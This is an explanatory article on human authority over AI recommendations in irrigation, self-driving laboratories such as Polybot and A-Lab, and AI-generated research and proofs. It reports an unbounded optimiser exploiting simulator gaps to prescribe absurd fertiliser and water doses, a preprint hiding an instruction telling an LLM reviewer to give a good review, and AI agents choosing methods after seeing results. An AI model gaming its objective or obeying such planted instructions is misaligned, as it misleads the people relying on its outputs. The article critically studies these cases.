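# Human authority over AI recommendations in science, farming, industry and the home

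## What it means for a person to decide on an AI recommendation

An AI recommendation is an action that a computer program proposes based on data, such as watering a plot, running a particular experiment next, opening a valve further or reordering washing powder. Some programs only make the recommendation and leave the rest to a person, while others also carry it out. Arrangements differ in who holds decision authority, which is the recognised right to accept, change or refuse a proposed action before it takes effect or while it is under way.

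Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, studied this question decades before the current wave of AI. They wrote about automation, which *Automation* (2003), a chapter in the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, defines broadly as a device or system doing by itself something that a person used to do. That definition covers both thermostats and chatbots. A table of thresholds and a neural network can both produce a bad proposal, and somebody has to be able to reject it.

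### One irrigation in five steps

A centre pivot is a long sprinkler pipe on wheels that turns around a fixed point in a field. In the summer of 2016, researchers working with the US Department of Agriculture used a program called ARSPivot to help run one over a corn field near Bushland, Texas. The program follows fixed rules and uses no machine learning. *Site specific irrigation management of a center pivot irrigation system*, by Andrade, O'Shaughnessy and Evett, describes the program's cycle in enough detail to follow a single watering from start to finish.

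A person first has to set the goal. At the start of the season, the user enters the details of the field, the crop and the machine. In the Texas trial, the researchers also assigned each plot a water level of 100, 50 or 30 percent to see how corn yields respond to water shortage.

Twelve infrared thermometers on the pipe then measure leaf temperature as the pivot passes over the field, and six more stand in well-watered spots for comparison. Corn heats up when it lacks water, so the program converts the difference between leaf and air temperature into a stress index from 0 to 1. It repeats this through the daylight hours and adds up the values.

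The program then makes a recommendation by looking up the total in a table. If most readings in a plot on the 100 percent level lie between 150 and 250, the table gives 25.4 mm of water. The same readings on the 30 percent level give 12.7 mm, and a plot with readings of 100 or less gets no water. The program draws the recommended depths for all the plots on a map.

At this point the user decides. He or she looks at the map, changes it if necessary and lets it go to the pivot's control panel. The pivot then applies the water, and the cycle begins again with new temperatures.

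The user of this system has authority over the goal and the decision, but the system measures, calculates and waters without anyone's approval.

A newer system divides the same steps differently. *Agri-SCHOLAR* (Charan, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) presents a weekly adviser for maize growers in South Asia. It relies on large language models (LLMs), which are programs that learn to generate text by training on vast amounts of it. The LLMs set upper and lower bounds on water and fertiliser, and an optimiser then tests schedules within those bounds on a crop simulator. In a replay of the 2023 season, the advisory for week six was one irrigation of 63 mm, with the explanation that soil moisture was running low after an 11-day dry spell. The whole test used simulated crops, so no real farmer received this advice. In actual use, the farmer would make the decision and do the watering.

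But the designers, not the farmer, set the goal. Their formula takes grain revenue and subtracts production costs and a "sustainability penalty", a price they put on harms such as leached nitrogen and lost soil carbon. A farmer who shares a failing well with three neighbours may value water far above the formula's price per millimetre. That farmer can refuse the 63 mm, but refusing does not produce a recommendation that fits the farmer's own aim.

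The bounds matter about as much as the goal. When Charan and colleagues removed them, the optimiser exploited gaps in the simulator. In the replay of 2019, it prescribed more than 6,000 kg of nitrogen per hectare and about six metres of water in the first week, and the simulated season ended in a loss. With fixed bounds taken from regional farming guidance, average profit was 2.5 percent higher than with the LLM's bounds, but the environmental penalty was 20 percent higher and some doses were too small for a farmer to apply. Whoever or whatever sets the bounds therefore makes much of the decision before any advice reaches the farm.

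Operating limits, strictly defined, are the range of actions that people have permitted a system to take, so bounds that an LLM writes for itself each week hardly qualify. *Grower-in-the-loop AI for Deployable Precision Fertilisation in Sustainable Agriculture* (2026) describes a firmer arrangement for winter wheat. An LLM revises the fertiliser schedule to suit the weather and the grower's practical constraints, but the season's total nitrogen may not exceed a baseline that a separate model calculated at sowing. An agronomist reviews each change and can stop it before it reaches the grower, who can still decline any change that the agronomist approves.

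### Levels of automation

The best-known scale for such arrangements comes from work on underwater robots. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied vehicles with mechanical arms and sensors that a person controls from a distance. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* recounts that they proposed their levels to counter the tendency at the time to think of a system as either automated or not. The version that later writers usually give has ten levels.

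| Level | What the computer does | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts | Manual work |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Advisory mode |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Advisory mode |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Advisory mode |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Advisory mode with approval of each action |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Supervision with override |
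| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Supervision with override |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Supervision in name, close to full automation |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it | Supervision in name, close to full automation |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Full automation |

Up to level 5, a human is in the loop, meaning that no action takes effect until a person approves it or carries it out. From level 6, the person is on the loop, meaning that the system acts by itself while somebody watches and can step in. A person overrides the system when they replace or cancel what it proposed or did.

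A small prototype shows how one device can move along the scale. *Development of a Smart Autonomous Irrigation System Using Iot and AI* (2025) describes a controller for potted plants with three modes. In the AI and AUTO modes, it uses closed-loop control, repeatedly measuring, deciding and watering without anyone approving each action. In MANUAL mode, it waits for a command from a phone app. The owner can switch modes if the controller malfunctions. If a sensor fails, the controller stops watering and notifies the owner.

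A single number for a system's level of automation still leaves out a lot. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and allows each its own level. On this model, the Texas pivot has highly automated sensing and analysis, chooses actions at about level 5 and carries them out automatically. Agri-SCHOLAR automates everything up to the choice and leaves the watering to the farmer. None of the four functions covers setting the goal, so a system can have a modest level on each and still pursue an aim that its user never chose.

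The scale is a good vocabulary for describing who may do what, but it is little help in predicting what people will do or how well they will do it. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a fellow researcher's critique, agree that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* adds that the 1978 scale was never meant as guidance for designers, although the FAA's design standard later included its own list of levels.

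### Authority, responsibility and liability

One person can have the right to decide while another answers for the result. Responsibility is the duty to answer for a decision and its results, whether or not the law sets a penalty. Liability is the legal duty to pay or be punished when a decision causes harm.

In this invented case, decision authority, responsibility and liability fall to different parties. A company owns a farm and employs an irrigation manager, who answers to the company for every watering. She lets the night worker accept or refuse the watering maps that the software recommends. One night he approves a map that puts far too much water on one plot, and the run-off ruins a neighbour's crop. The worker had decision authority. The manager has responsibility, so she must explain why nobody caught the mistake. In many legal systems, the company is liable because employers must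 pay for harm that employees do in the course of their work, even though nobody in its head office saw the map. Under a different contract or in a different country, the software's maker might have to pay part of the damages.

Aviation shows how control and responsibility can be separated. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) points out that an autopilot and a flight management system control almost everything a modern aircraft does in the air, yet US regulations make the pilots legally responsible for its operation, and courts have consistently upheld this. The arrangement is sound as long as the pilots can take over when needed.

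### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, doubted that people in such jobs could do what their employers expected of them. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about factories and power plants. She observed that designers who regard the human operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

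Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few smooth actions. After a long period of only watching, the same operator may make the process swing above and below the target, then struggle to tell whether a fault or clumsy handling is the cause. Yet people usually take over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

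Watching is no easier. Studies of attention had found that even highly motivated people can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Bainbridge saw a deeper difficulty in how managers divide the work. They install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person can, and then give a person what she called the "impossible task" of checking those decisions as they happen.

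Her remedies included regular periods of hands-on control, practice on simulators, and automatic systems that fail obviously. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not supply one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. The most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, might require the most spending on training.

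The paper is brief and bases its argument on earlier studies and industrial examples, and it does not apply equally to every arrangement. The limit on attention matters most for a human on the loop who waits for a rare fault. A grower who approves an irrigation map every few days does not have to keep watch like this. The loss of skill affects both because, as Bainbridge remarked, people who follow advice get no practice in working out the answer themselves.

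### When authority is effective

A contract or a law can name the person who has the last word. Whether that person can use it depends on four conditions.

A person deciding on a recommendation must know the state of what they are controlling and the reasons for the recommendation. Bainbridge mentions manual operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Agri-SCHOLAR's advisories help by printing the recent rainfall, the length of the dry spell and a reason. A grower can check the Texas table by hand, but no farmer can retrace the search that produces Agri-SCHOLAR's dose, which simulates at least 25 seasons in each round.

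Competence means being able to judge an AI's recommendation and to manage without it. A farmer who rejects a recommended 63 mm still has to choose another amount, even if it is zero.

How long a person has to decide depends on the process. A map for the next irrigation can wait until later in the morning. In some industrial plants an operator has several minutes to find out what is happening, and in a pressurised water reactor a fast failure may allow only seconds. If a system at level 6 on the scale is badly designed, the veto expires before a person can understand the proposal, so they can't use it to make an informed decision.

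To be able to refuse a recommendation, a person needs a working control and permission to use it. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. The operators had the switch but evidently did not feel free to use it with a manager in the room. She told the story to show how much their skill mattered to them, and did not say whether the plant ran better or worse under manual control.

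If any of these is missing, approval becomes a formality.

### Trusting too much and too little

Someone who meets all four conditions can still judge badly because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's advice, or overlook a problem it didn't flag, despite evidence to the contrary. For example, a grower might walk past standing water in the morning, then approve a map that, because of a faulty thermometer, prescribes 25 mm of water for the same plot.

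Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a system's advice even when it is at least as good as a person's. In the Texas trial, plots the software scheduled yielded 11.0 tonnes of grain per hectare at the lowest water level, compared with 9.4 for plots scheduled from weekly manual readings of soil moisture. At the two higher water levels, the yields did not differ significantly. A grower on similar land who knew these figures and still rejected every map just because a computer had drawn it would show algorithm aversion.

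Many refusals have more ordinary causes. Hornbæk, in *Introduction to Human-Computer Interaction*, describes a study with a simulated crane in which whether people relied on the automation depended on how accurate they thought it was and how easy they found the task by hand. Bias or aversion therefore cannot be identified by counting approvals and refusals without also knowing whether the advice was right.

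### The moral crumple zone

A person who formally has the final say but little actual control can be blamed when an accident happens. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) noted a growing number of jobs in which operators have very great responsibility and very little to do. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this outcome after studying several well-known accidents and their press coverage. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers who work in industry.

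The Observer places the safety driver of a self-driving Uber car in that position. The driver's job was to watch the software drive, and after a fatal crash the driver was the nearest person to blame.

Elish's term "crumple zone" applies only to operators who are blamed despite having had limited control. The four conditions help to establish how much control a person had. An operator who saw the danger, knew what to do, had time to do it and could have stopped the machine is at fault in the ordinary way. If the machine gave no warning until the last second, much of the fault belongs to those who designed the job.

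## Laboratories where software chooses the next experiment

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the next experiment and robots carry it out, usually without anyone approving the individual choice. A grower, by contrast, can check an irrigation map before any water flows. Chemists and materials scientists build these laboratories because a new material has far more possible recipes than a team could try by hand. The people in charge still decide some things, such as what to look for and which ingredients to rule out. At Polybot, a robotic laboratory near Chicago, researchers could also redirect the search partway through. At A-Lab in California, researchers mostly judged the results afterwards, and other chemists then disputed their judgement.

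### How the loop works

Suppose a team wants a plastic film that conducts electricity as well as possible, and a robot can lay the film down at different temperatures and speeds. The team starts with a few experiments spread over the permitted range. A statistical model fitted to the results then predicts the film's conductivity for every untried recipe, meaning a combination of temperature and speed, and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The uncertainty is small close to recipes the robot has already tried and large far from them. A selection rule uses both the prediction and the uncertainty to pick the next recipe. The robot makes and measures the film, the result goes into the model, and the cycle repeats.

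One widely used selection rule is expected improvement, which Polybot also used:

EI = (μ − b) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), where z = (μ − b) / σ

Here μ is the predicted score, σ is its uncertainty (the standard deviation) and b is the best score so far. Φ(z) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of z, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at z. The result is the average amount by which the new film would beat b, counting any shortfall as zero.

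In an invented example, the best film so far scores 100. Recipe A is close to that film's recipe, and the model predicts a score of 104 with an uncertainty of 3. Recipe B is in an untested region, and the model predicts 98 with an uncertainty of 15. For A, z is 1.33 and the expected improvement is 4 × 0.909 + 3 × 0.164, or about 4.1. For B, z is −0.13 and the expected improvement is −2 × 0.447 + 15 × 0.395, or about 5.0. The robot therefore makes B. The model predicts that B will fall short of the record, but B has a fair chance of beating it by a wide margin. If B scores 112, A's expected improvement falls to almost zero. If B scores 90, the model lowers its predictions for recipes near B, and the robot probably makes A next.

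A chemist watching the robot might have picked A and thought B a mistake. To judge the choice fairly, she would need to know the uncertainties as well as the predictions.

The formula also leaves out much that she might care about, including cost and danger, unless somebody builds them into the score or limits the range of recipes. Chemistry World gives the example of data that point towards higher temperatures, in which case a person should decide how to proceed safely.

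### Polybot and its adviser

Polybot belongs to Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Dai, Chan and colleagues used it to study polymers that conduct both ions and electrons, which could be useful in wearable electronics. Their paper, *Adaptive AI decision interface for autonomous electronic material discovery*, appeared as a preprint in April 2025 and in *Nature Chemical Engineering* that December.

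The robots deposited the polymer on a surface, built transistors from it and measured how well the transistors moved and stored charge. The software could vary the concentration of the solution, the temperature and speed of deposition, and features of the surface. These settings could be combined in more than 4,300 ways, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *"AI adviser" accelerates robotic design of advanced electronic materials*.

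A second program, the AI adviser, monitored the first. It analysed the data as they came in, compared the performance of different algorithms and showed the researchers the trends on a live stream. In UChicago PME's *"AI advisor" helps self-driving labs share control*, the project's leader, Jie Xu, explains that when performance declines, the adviser prompts the researchers to decide whether to switch strategy or change the range of recipes that the software may search. Her colleague Henry Chan describes the human actions as optional. Individual experiments therefore went ahead without approval, but changes to the search required a person's decision.

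The researchers made two such changes. After 12 trials, the gains were getting smaller, so they followed the adviser's suggestion to switch to another model. The adviser's analysis showed that deposition speed contributed most to the improvement, so they widened the range of speeds. Argonne National Laboratory reports that performance rose after both changes and that the study took only 64 experiments.

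The wider speed range is the better example of human authority. A selection rule can only choose among the recipes that people allow, so it could never have tried a speed outside the original range. The researchers changed that operating limit, which nobody had authorised the software to do by itself.

The best result was 150 percent higher than with spin-coating, a routine way of making such films in which a drop of solution spreads across a spinning surface. UChicago PME calls spin-coating the "previous cutting-edge technique", which makes the gain sound like an improvement on the best earlier material. The comparison also doesn't show how Polybot would have done without its researchers, because the spin-coated films differ from Polybot's in how they were deposited as well as in how the recipe was chosen.

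To measure what the people added, a team would have to run several searches from the same starting data. Researchers would respond to the adviser in some searches, while in others the software would switch models and widen the range on its own by a fixed rule. Dai and colleagues changed the model but not the person's role, so their comparison can show whether a different model searches better, but not whether a human had to decide on the switch. The adviser suggested the switch and the researchers agreed to it, which an automatic rule could have done as well. Widening the speed range probably took more judgement, but the study does not test that either.

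### A-Lab's seventeen days

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's A-Lab makes inorganic powders by mixing and heating other powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes 17 days of continuous operation. The corrected paper reports 353 recipes for 57 target compounds, of which the laboratory made 36.

People decided a lot before the robots started. They drew the targets from the Materials Project, a public database of known and predicted materials, using a program with filters they had set. They ruled out radioactive, toxic and very rare elements. Of the 432 remaining candidates, 146 were predicted to be stable in air, and the team chose 57 whose ingredients it could readily get. The researchers also decided that an attempt would count as a success if the target made up more than half of the product.

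From then on, the software made most of the decisions. Models trained on published recipes proposed up to five ways of making each compound. Robots weighed and mixed the ingredients, heated them in one of four furnaces, ground the product and put it in an X-ray diffractometer. This instrument shines X-rays at a powder and records the angles at which they scatter. Each crystal structure produces a pattern of peaks, which two machine-learning models used to work out what the powder contained.

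In one laboratory, an algorithm proposed a new recipe if the product contained too little of the target material. Some reactions get stuck at a stable intermediate compound, with little energy left to drive the last step, so the algorithm looked for routes that avoid this. For one calcium iron phosphate, it found a route with 77 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom available for the last step, up from 8, and the yield rose by about 70 percent.

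During the run, people refilled powders, cleaned sample holders and dealt with faults, but they did not approve recipes one by one. They analysed some patterns by hand when the automatic fit was poor. They later rechecked all the patterns to confirm the results, but this did not affect which experiments the laboratory ran.

### The dispute over its results

The original paper claimed 41 new compounds from 58 targets. Chemists soon objected, first on social media and then in print. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* quotes Robert Palgrave of University College London, who said some of the fitted models were "utterly, completely different" from the data.

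In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues, including Palgrave, examined each product. They counted 36 compounds classed as full successes in the original paper, including two that researchers had finished by hand, and found at least one error in the analysis of 35. Some analyses had several errors. These 36 compounds are not the same 36 as in the corrected paper.

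| Error found by Leeman and colleagues | Compounds, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The model fits the X-ray data very poorly | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one it had predicted | 8 |
| No evidence that the atoms have the predicted order | 24 |
| The compound was already in the standard database | 3 |

The most common error involves compounds with two similar metals. The Materials Project predicts a structure in which each metal has its own places in the crystal, but the two metals often share places at random, and chemists had already made many of these disordered versions. The ordered version would show extra peaks, but they can be too faint to see if the metals have similar numbers of electrons.

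One of the powders contained lead, antimony and tin. Leeman and colleagues could explain its whole diffraction pattern with a disordered compound known since the 1980s and some tin oxide. They concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials and that automated analysis of such patterns was not yet reliable. They admitted that their own fits were imperfect because they had to reconstruct the measurements from the published plots.

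Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work with Yan Zeng, replied on LinkedIn that he had no doubt a human could analyse the samples better, but that "it was our objective to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve". Chemistry in Australia, which quotes his reply, was not satisfied, because a paper in *Nature* lends authority to the chemistry as well as to the demonstration. This seems right, since the paper was published under people's names, and claiming that 41 new compounds exist requires better evidence than reporting what the software concluded.

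In *Author Correction*, published in January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes from 57 targets. They then reanalysed the patterns by hand, confirming 36 of the 40 and calling the other four inconclusive. Reviewers checked this second analysis.

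The automated analysis was inconclusive for one in ten reported successes. *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* (Dairaghi, 2026) gives a rate of 12 percent for wrong identifications. That matches five out of 41, but one of those five dropped out because of the training data, and the other four were inconclusive, not necessarily wrong.

In the correction, Szymanski and colleagues give up the claim that matters most to the critics, but they do not accept all of the critics' analysis. They count a synthesis as successful even if the atoms are partly disordered, whereas Leeman and colleagues treat the disordered version as a different and usually known material. Both groups can therefore be right about many of the same powders. They still disagree about the quality of the fits, and Szymanski and colleagues maintain that none of the 36 cases can be fitted satisfactorily without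 the target.

Not all later papers account for the revised A-Lab count. In *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (2026), da Silva, Du and Eyal present A-Lab as a warning. A few paragraphs later they praise "Szymanski et al. (2023)" as a successful collaboration between people and AI in which, they say, experts checked every candidate before anyone claimed a discovery. This appears to be the A-Lab paper, although they describe its products as battery materials. If so, they have the order of events wrong, because the analysis that changed the count came after publication.

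Another article from 2026, *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery*, still lists the A-Lab paper under its old title, which used the word "novel" instead of "inorganic" to describe the materials. The copy of the A-Lab paper in the public archive PubMed Central has the corrected text but keeps a one-sentence summary that mentions 41 novel compounds. By contrast, *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) cites the correction next to the original, and *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the corrected figures and the narrower meaning of "new".

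### Language models in the laboratory

A-Lab already used a kind of language model, trained on 33,343 procedures from the scientific literature, for its first recipes. The model found the known material most similar to the target and used its ingredients. Of the 36 compounds in the corrected count, 30 came from these recipes. But the model could only suggest ingredients, while a general-purpose LLM can write a complete plan from a plain-English request.

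In *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery*, researchers at Johns Hopkins University had LLMs write synthesis plans, while people did nearly everything else. One researcher designed all the human plans and also generated the LLMs' plans. Six people made the materials and measured the powders, and a seventh examined single crystals. Two of the team compared the human plans with those of different LLMs. This is advisory mode, in which a bad plan has no effect unless a chemist decides to try it. Since the same researcher wrote one set of plans, generated the other and helped to compare them, the comparison depends heavily on that person's skill and fairness.

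Connecting an LLM to laboratory equipment would give it more authority, even if it got no better at chemistry. A-Lab's control software accepts jobs from both researchers and decision-making programs. If an LLM submitted its plans to this software, the furnaces would heat whatever it proposed, unless people had set limits or required approval. People would still have to fill the powder bottles and clean the sample holders, but these chores would give them little say over the research.

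### Who sets the goals

Many researchers want people to set the goals and limits and interpret the results, while machines do the searching in between. Xu argues that AI is good at analysing data but poor at making decisions when data are scarce, and that experienced researchers do better in those cases. Chemistry World adds that people bring knowledge from theory, experience and intuition that is hard to write into a program. It also warns that closed-loop experiments favour chemistry that is easy to automate, even if the answers lie elsewhere.

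The A-Lab team had full authority over the software's goal, but they chose one that suited a fast demonstration better than a claim of discovery. The software stopped working on a target compound once it made up more than half of the powder. Leeman and colleagues call this threshold anomalous, because chemists normally want a nearly pure sample before they claim a new material. Impurities make it hard to establish what the material is made of. The team also heated each sample for only four hours, and many of the powders contained prominent by-products.

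Critics of this division of labour object that human control becomes nominal when the machines work fast. Da Silva and colleagues apply Bainbridge's ironies to laboratories and add a newer one from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, that the more capable an AI system is, the harder it is for the people who should monitor it to understand what it does. They also worry that young scientists who have never done the work by hand may not know how a pipette feels when something is wrong, or when to distrust an automated result.

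A-Lab ran 353 experiments in 17 days, or about 21 a day. If a careful manual analysis takes two hours, one crystallographer working eight hours every day would get through 68 of them in that time. The two hours are an assumption, but she would fall behind even at half an hour each.

One remedy is to send her only the difficult cases. Dairaghi reports that the A-Lab group has since published a method that flags ambiguous results for a human expert. This helps as long as the software is uncertain when it is likely to be wrong. In the 2023 system, the confidence score was the share of 100 variants of a neural network that gave the same answer. All the variants had learned from the same simulated patterns, so they could make the same mistake, and nobody would check it. An expert who also checked a random sample of the confident answers would find out how often this happens.

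The objection is weaker for goals and limits, because people can take as long as they like to set them before the robots start. Polybot's researchers also had time to think during the run, since they only had to decide on occasional changes to the search.

Publication can also wait for human checks. After Polybot's 64 experiments, the team picked ten representative samples and examined their structure with X-rays and other methods, partly at another laboratory. Checking A-Lab's original 41 compounds at two hours each would have taken the crystallographer about ten working days. That would be enough to protect the published claims, but it would come too late to help the search itself, because the software stopped trying to make a compound whenever it wrongly concluded that it had succeeded.

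## Who answers for a scientific claim that an AI produced

When critics found faults in the A-Lab paper, its human authors reanalysed the data and published a correction. Journals rely on the people who sign a paper to answer for it, however much of the work a machine did. This works well when a paper has a few authors who have read every line, but it is harder to sustain when a company publishes hundreds of AI-generated proofs in one day, as OpenAI did in October 2026.

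### Why an AI cannot be an author

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) advises journals on research conduct. It holds that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for the submitted work. They also have no legal standing, so they cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement. Authors who use AI to write text, make images or analyse data must disclose it in the paper.

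The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE, 2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* tells authors not to list an AI as an author or cite it as one. People remain responsible for reviewing whatever they produce with AI's help, because AI can generate text that sounds authoritative but is wrong.

The rule excludes LLMs even when a person who contributed as much would often be named an author, because authorship brings duties as well as credit. A human author can receive a complaint, hand over the raw data, admit a mistake and lose their reputation. An LLM can generate a defence of a disputed step, but it loses nothing if the defence is wrong, and its maker may have retired that version by the time anyone asks.

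Credit and responsibility can also go to different parties. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, presents ten proofs that one of its models generated. OpenAI wrote that claiming human authorship would misrepresent how the proofs came about, but its staff helped prepare the manuscripts and the company took responsibility for their correctness.

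Mathematicians traditionally expect more of an author. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) consists of nine researchers who advise AI companies without pay. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) describes the norm that authors should understand their paper's argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. If none of a company's staff understands a proof, the company can promise to correct it but cannot explain it at a seminar and answer questions.

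### Penalties for unchecked text

Physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers on the server arXiv before peer review. In May 2026 arXiv warned that authors who submit unchecked LLM output risk a one-year ban. Research Information quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, as saying that each author takes full responsibility for a paper's contents "irrespective of how the contents were generated".

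arXiv imposes its one-year ban only when there is unmistakable evidence that nobody checked the text. CERN Courier (2026) gives as examples references to nonexistent papers and a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers from an experiment. An algorithm flags suspect papers, and readers can report others. After the ban, some authors must get new work through peer review elsewhere before arXiv will accept it. This requirement typically applies three times.

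arXiv usually holds all co-authors jointly responsible, provided that they agreed to be listed. If the paper comes from a collaboration of thousands, it leaves the collaboration to find and punish the member who posted it.

This standard is easy to meet, because an author who deletes the model's notes and looks up every reference, but never examines the analysis, leaves no such evidence. The ban would not have caught the misread X-ray patterns at A-Lab. Research integrity experts told Times Higher Education that arXiv may find the rule impossible to enforce at scale, even for invented references (*Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, 2026).

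Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. About one in 277 of those published in the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that does not exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023.

Journals can retract such papers, but some are written by the people who should be catching them. Taylor & Francis retracted an editorial by three editors of one of its education journals after they failed to explain its fake references. The publisher of a biomechanics journal retracted a paper whose preprint contained a hidden instruction to give it a "balanced but ultimately good review". Such an instruction works only if a reviewer gives the paper to an LLM. In that case, it is possible that neither the author nor the reviewer judged the science, although both formally did their jobs.

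### Choosing which results to report

Even when an AI supplies all the ideas, people may still decide which ones to pursue. Google's AI co-scientist uses LLMs to generate many hypotheses and rank them against each other. A laboratory can test only a few of them, so scientists choose which ones to test.

That choice affects how much a positive result means. Suppose a system ranks 1,000 possible drugs and a laboratory tests the top 40. The test wrongly shows an effect for one useless drug in 20. If none of the 40 works, the laboratory should still expect about two apparent successes. A paper that reports those two and leaves out the other 38 would mislead readers, even if every measurement in it is accurate. Its authors must therefore answer for the selection as well as the measurements.

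The same problem affects claims that an AI can write publishable research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer can submit many AI-generated papers to a conference, announce the acceptances and keep quiet about the rest. They instead gave an AI agent (an LLM that can run programs and use the web by itself) the main question of a research paper that was not yet public. The researchers who wrote that paper then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

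The researchers did this with two papers, one about the personas that LLMs adopt and how far people can control them, and the other about detecting when a model's input data have drifted from its training data. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model usage and a separate budget for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty rented machines. On a scale from 1 to 6, the original authors gave the persona paper a 2 and the detector paper a 1, both clear rejections. David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, found the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand" and thought that the agent had made its choices after seeing the results. Viet Nguyen objected to the reasoning in the detector paper because the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked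 and concluded that no such signal could.

The agents' logs help explain the failures. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The detector agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours, then spent days documenting a negative result. An AI reviewer rejected every draft that either agent sent it. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

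The AI reviews mentioned many of the faults that the human reviewers found, but mixed them with a lot of minor complaints. The agents lacked a sense of which faults were fatal. The researchers found no faked results, and the agents supplied code to reproduce their findings. But a scientist who signed the detector paper could have reproduced every number in it and still vouched for a conclusion that did not follow.

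Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The team repeated the detector task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same failures, although that agent found a better dataset. They plan to test newer models, which may do better.

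### What a proof checker settles

A computer can verify a mathematical proof one step at a time, a check that most other research lacks. A person or a program writes the theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language made for this purpose, and each step must follow from definitions, axioms or earlier results. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one writes the numbers as 2k and 2m and shows that their sum is 2(k + m). Lean would reject the proof if the last line had 2(k − m) instead.

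On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that many of the proofs come with Lean versions and that the company will add more. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean version. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports the company's estimate that about half of the results were published without full verification, though the two figures may measure slightly different things.

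Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that these first withdrawals were due to a sign error, which had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Fakti credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the error, while Infobae credits outside experts. A complete and faithful Lean version would have exposed the error.

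But Lean cannot check whether a theorem written in its language means what the paper claims. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If somebody carelessly defined "prime" to include every odd number, the proof would be trivial, because every even number is 1 plus an odd number, and Lean would accept it. A mathematician would have to read the definition to notice that the theorem was not Goldbach's conjecture.

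In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean version of the proof does not match the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a solution. OpenAI said that its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the Lean check supports the claim that the problem is solved, but someone still needs to check the written paper separately.

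### Who can read 722 manuscripts

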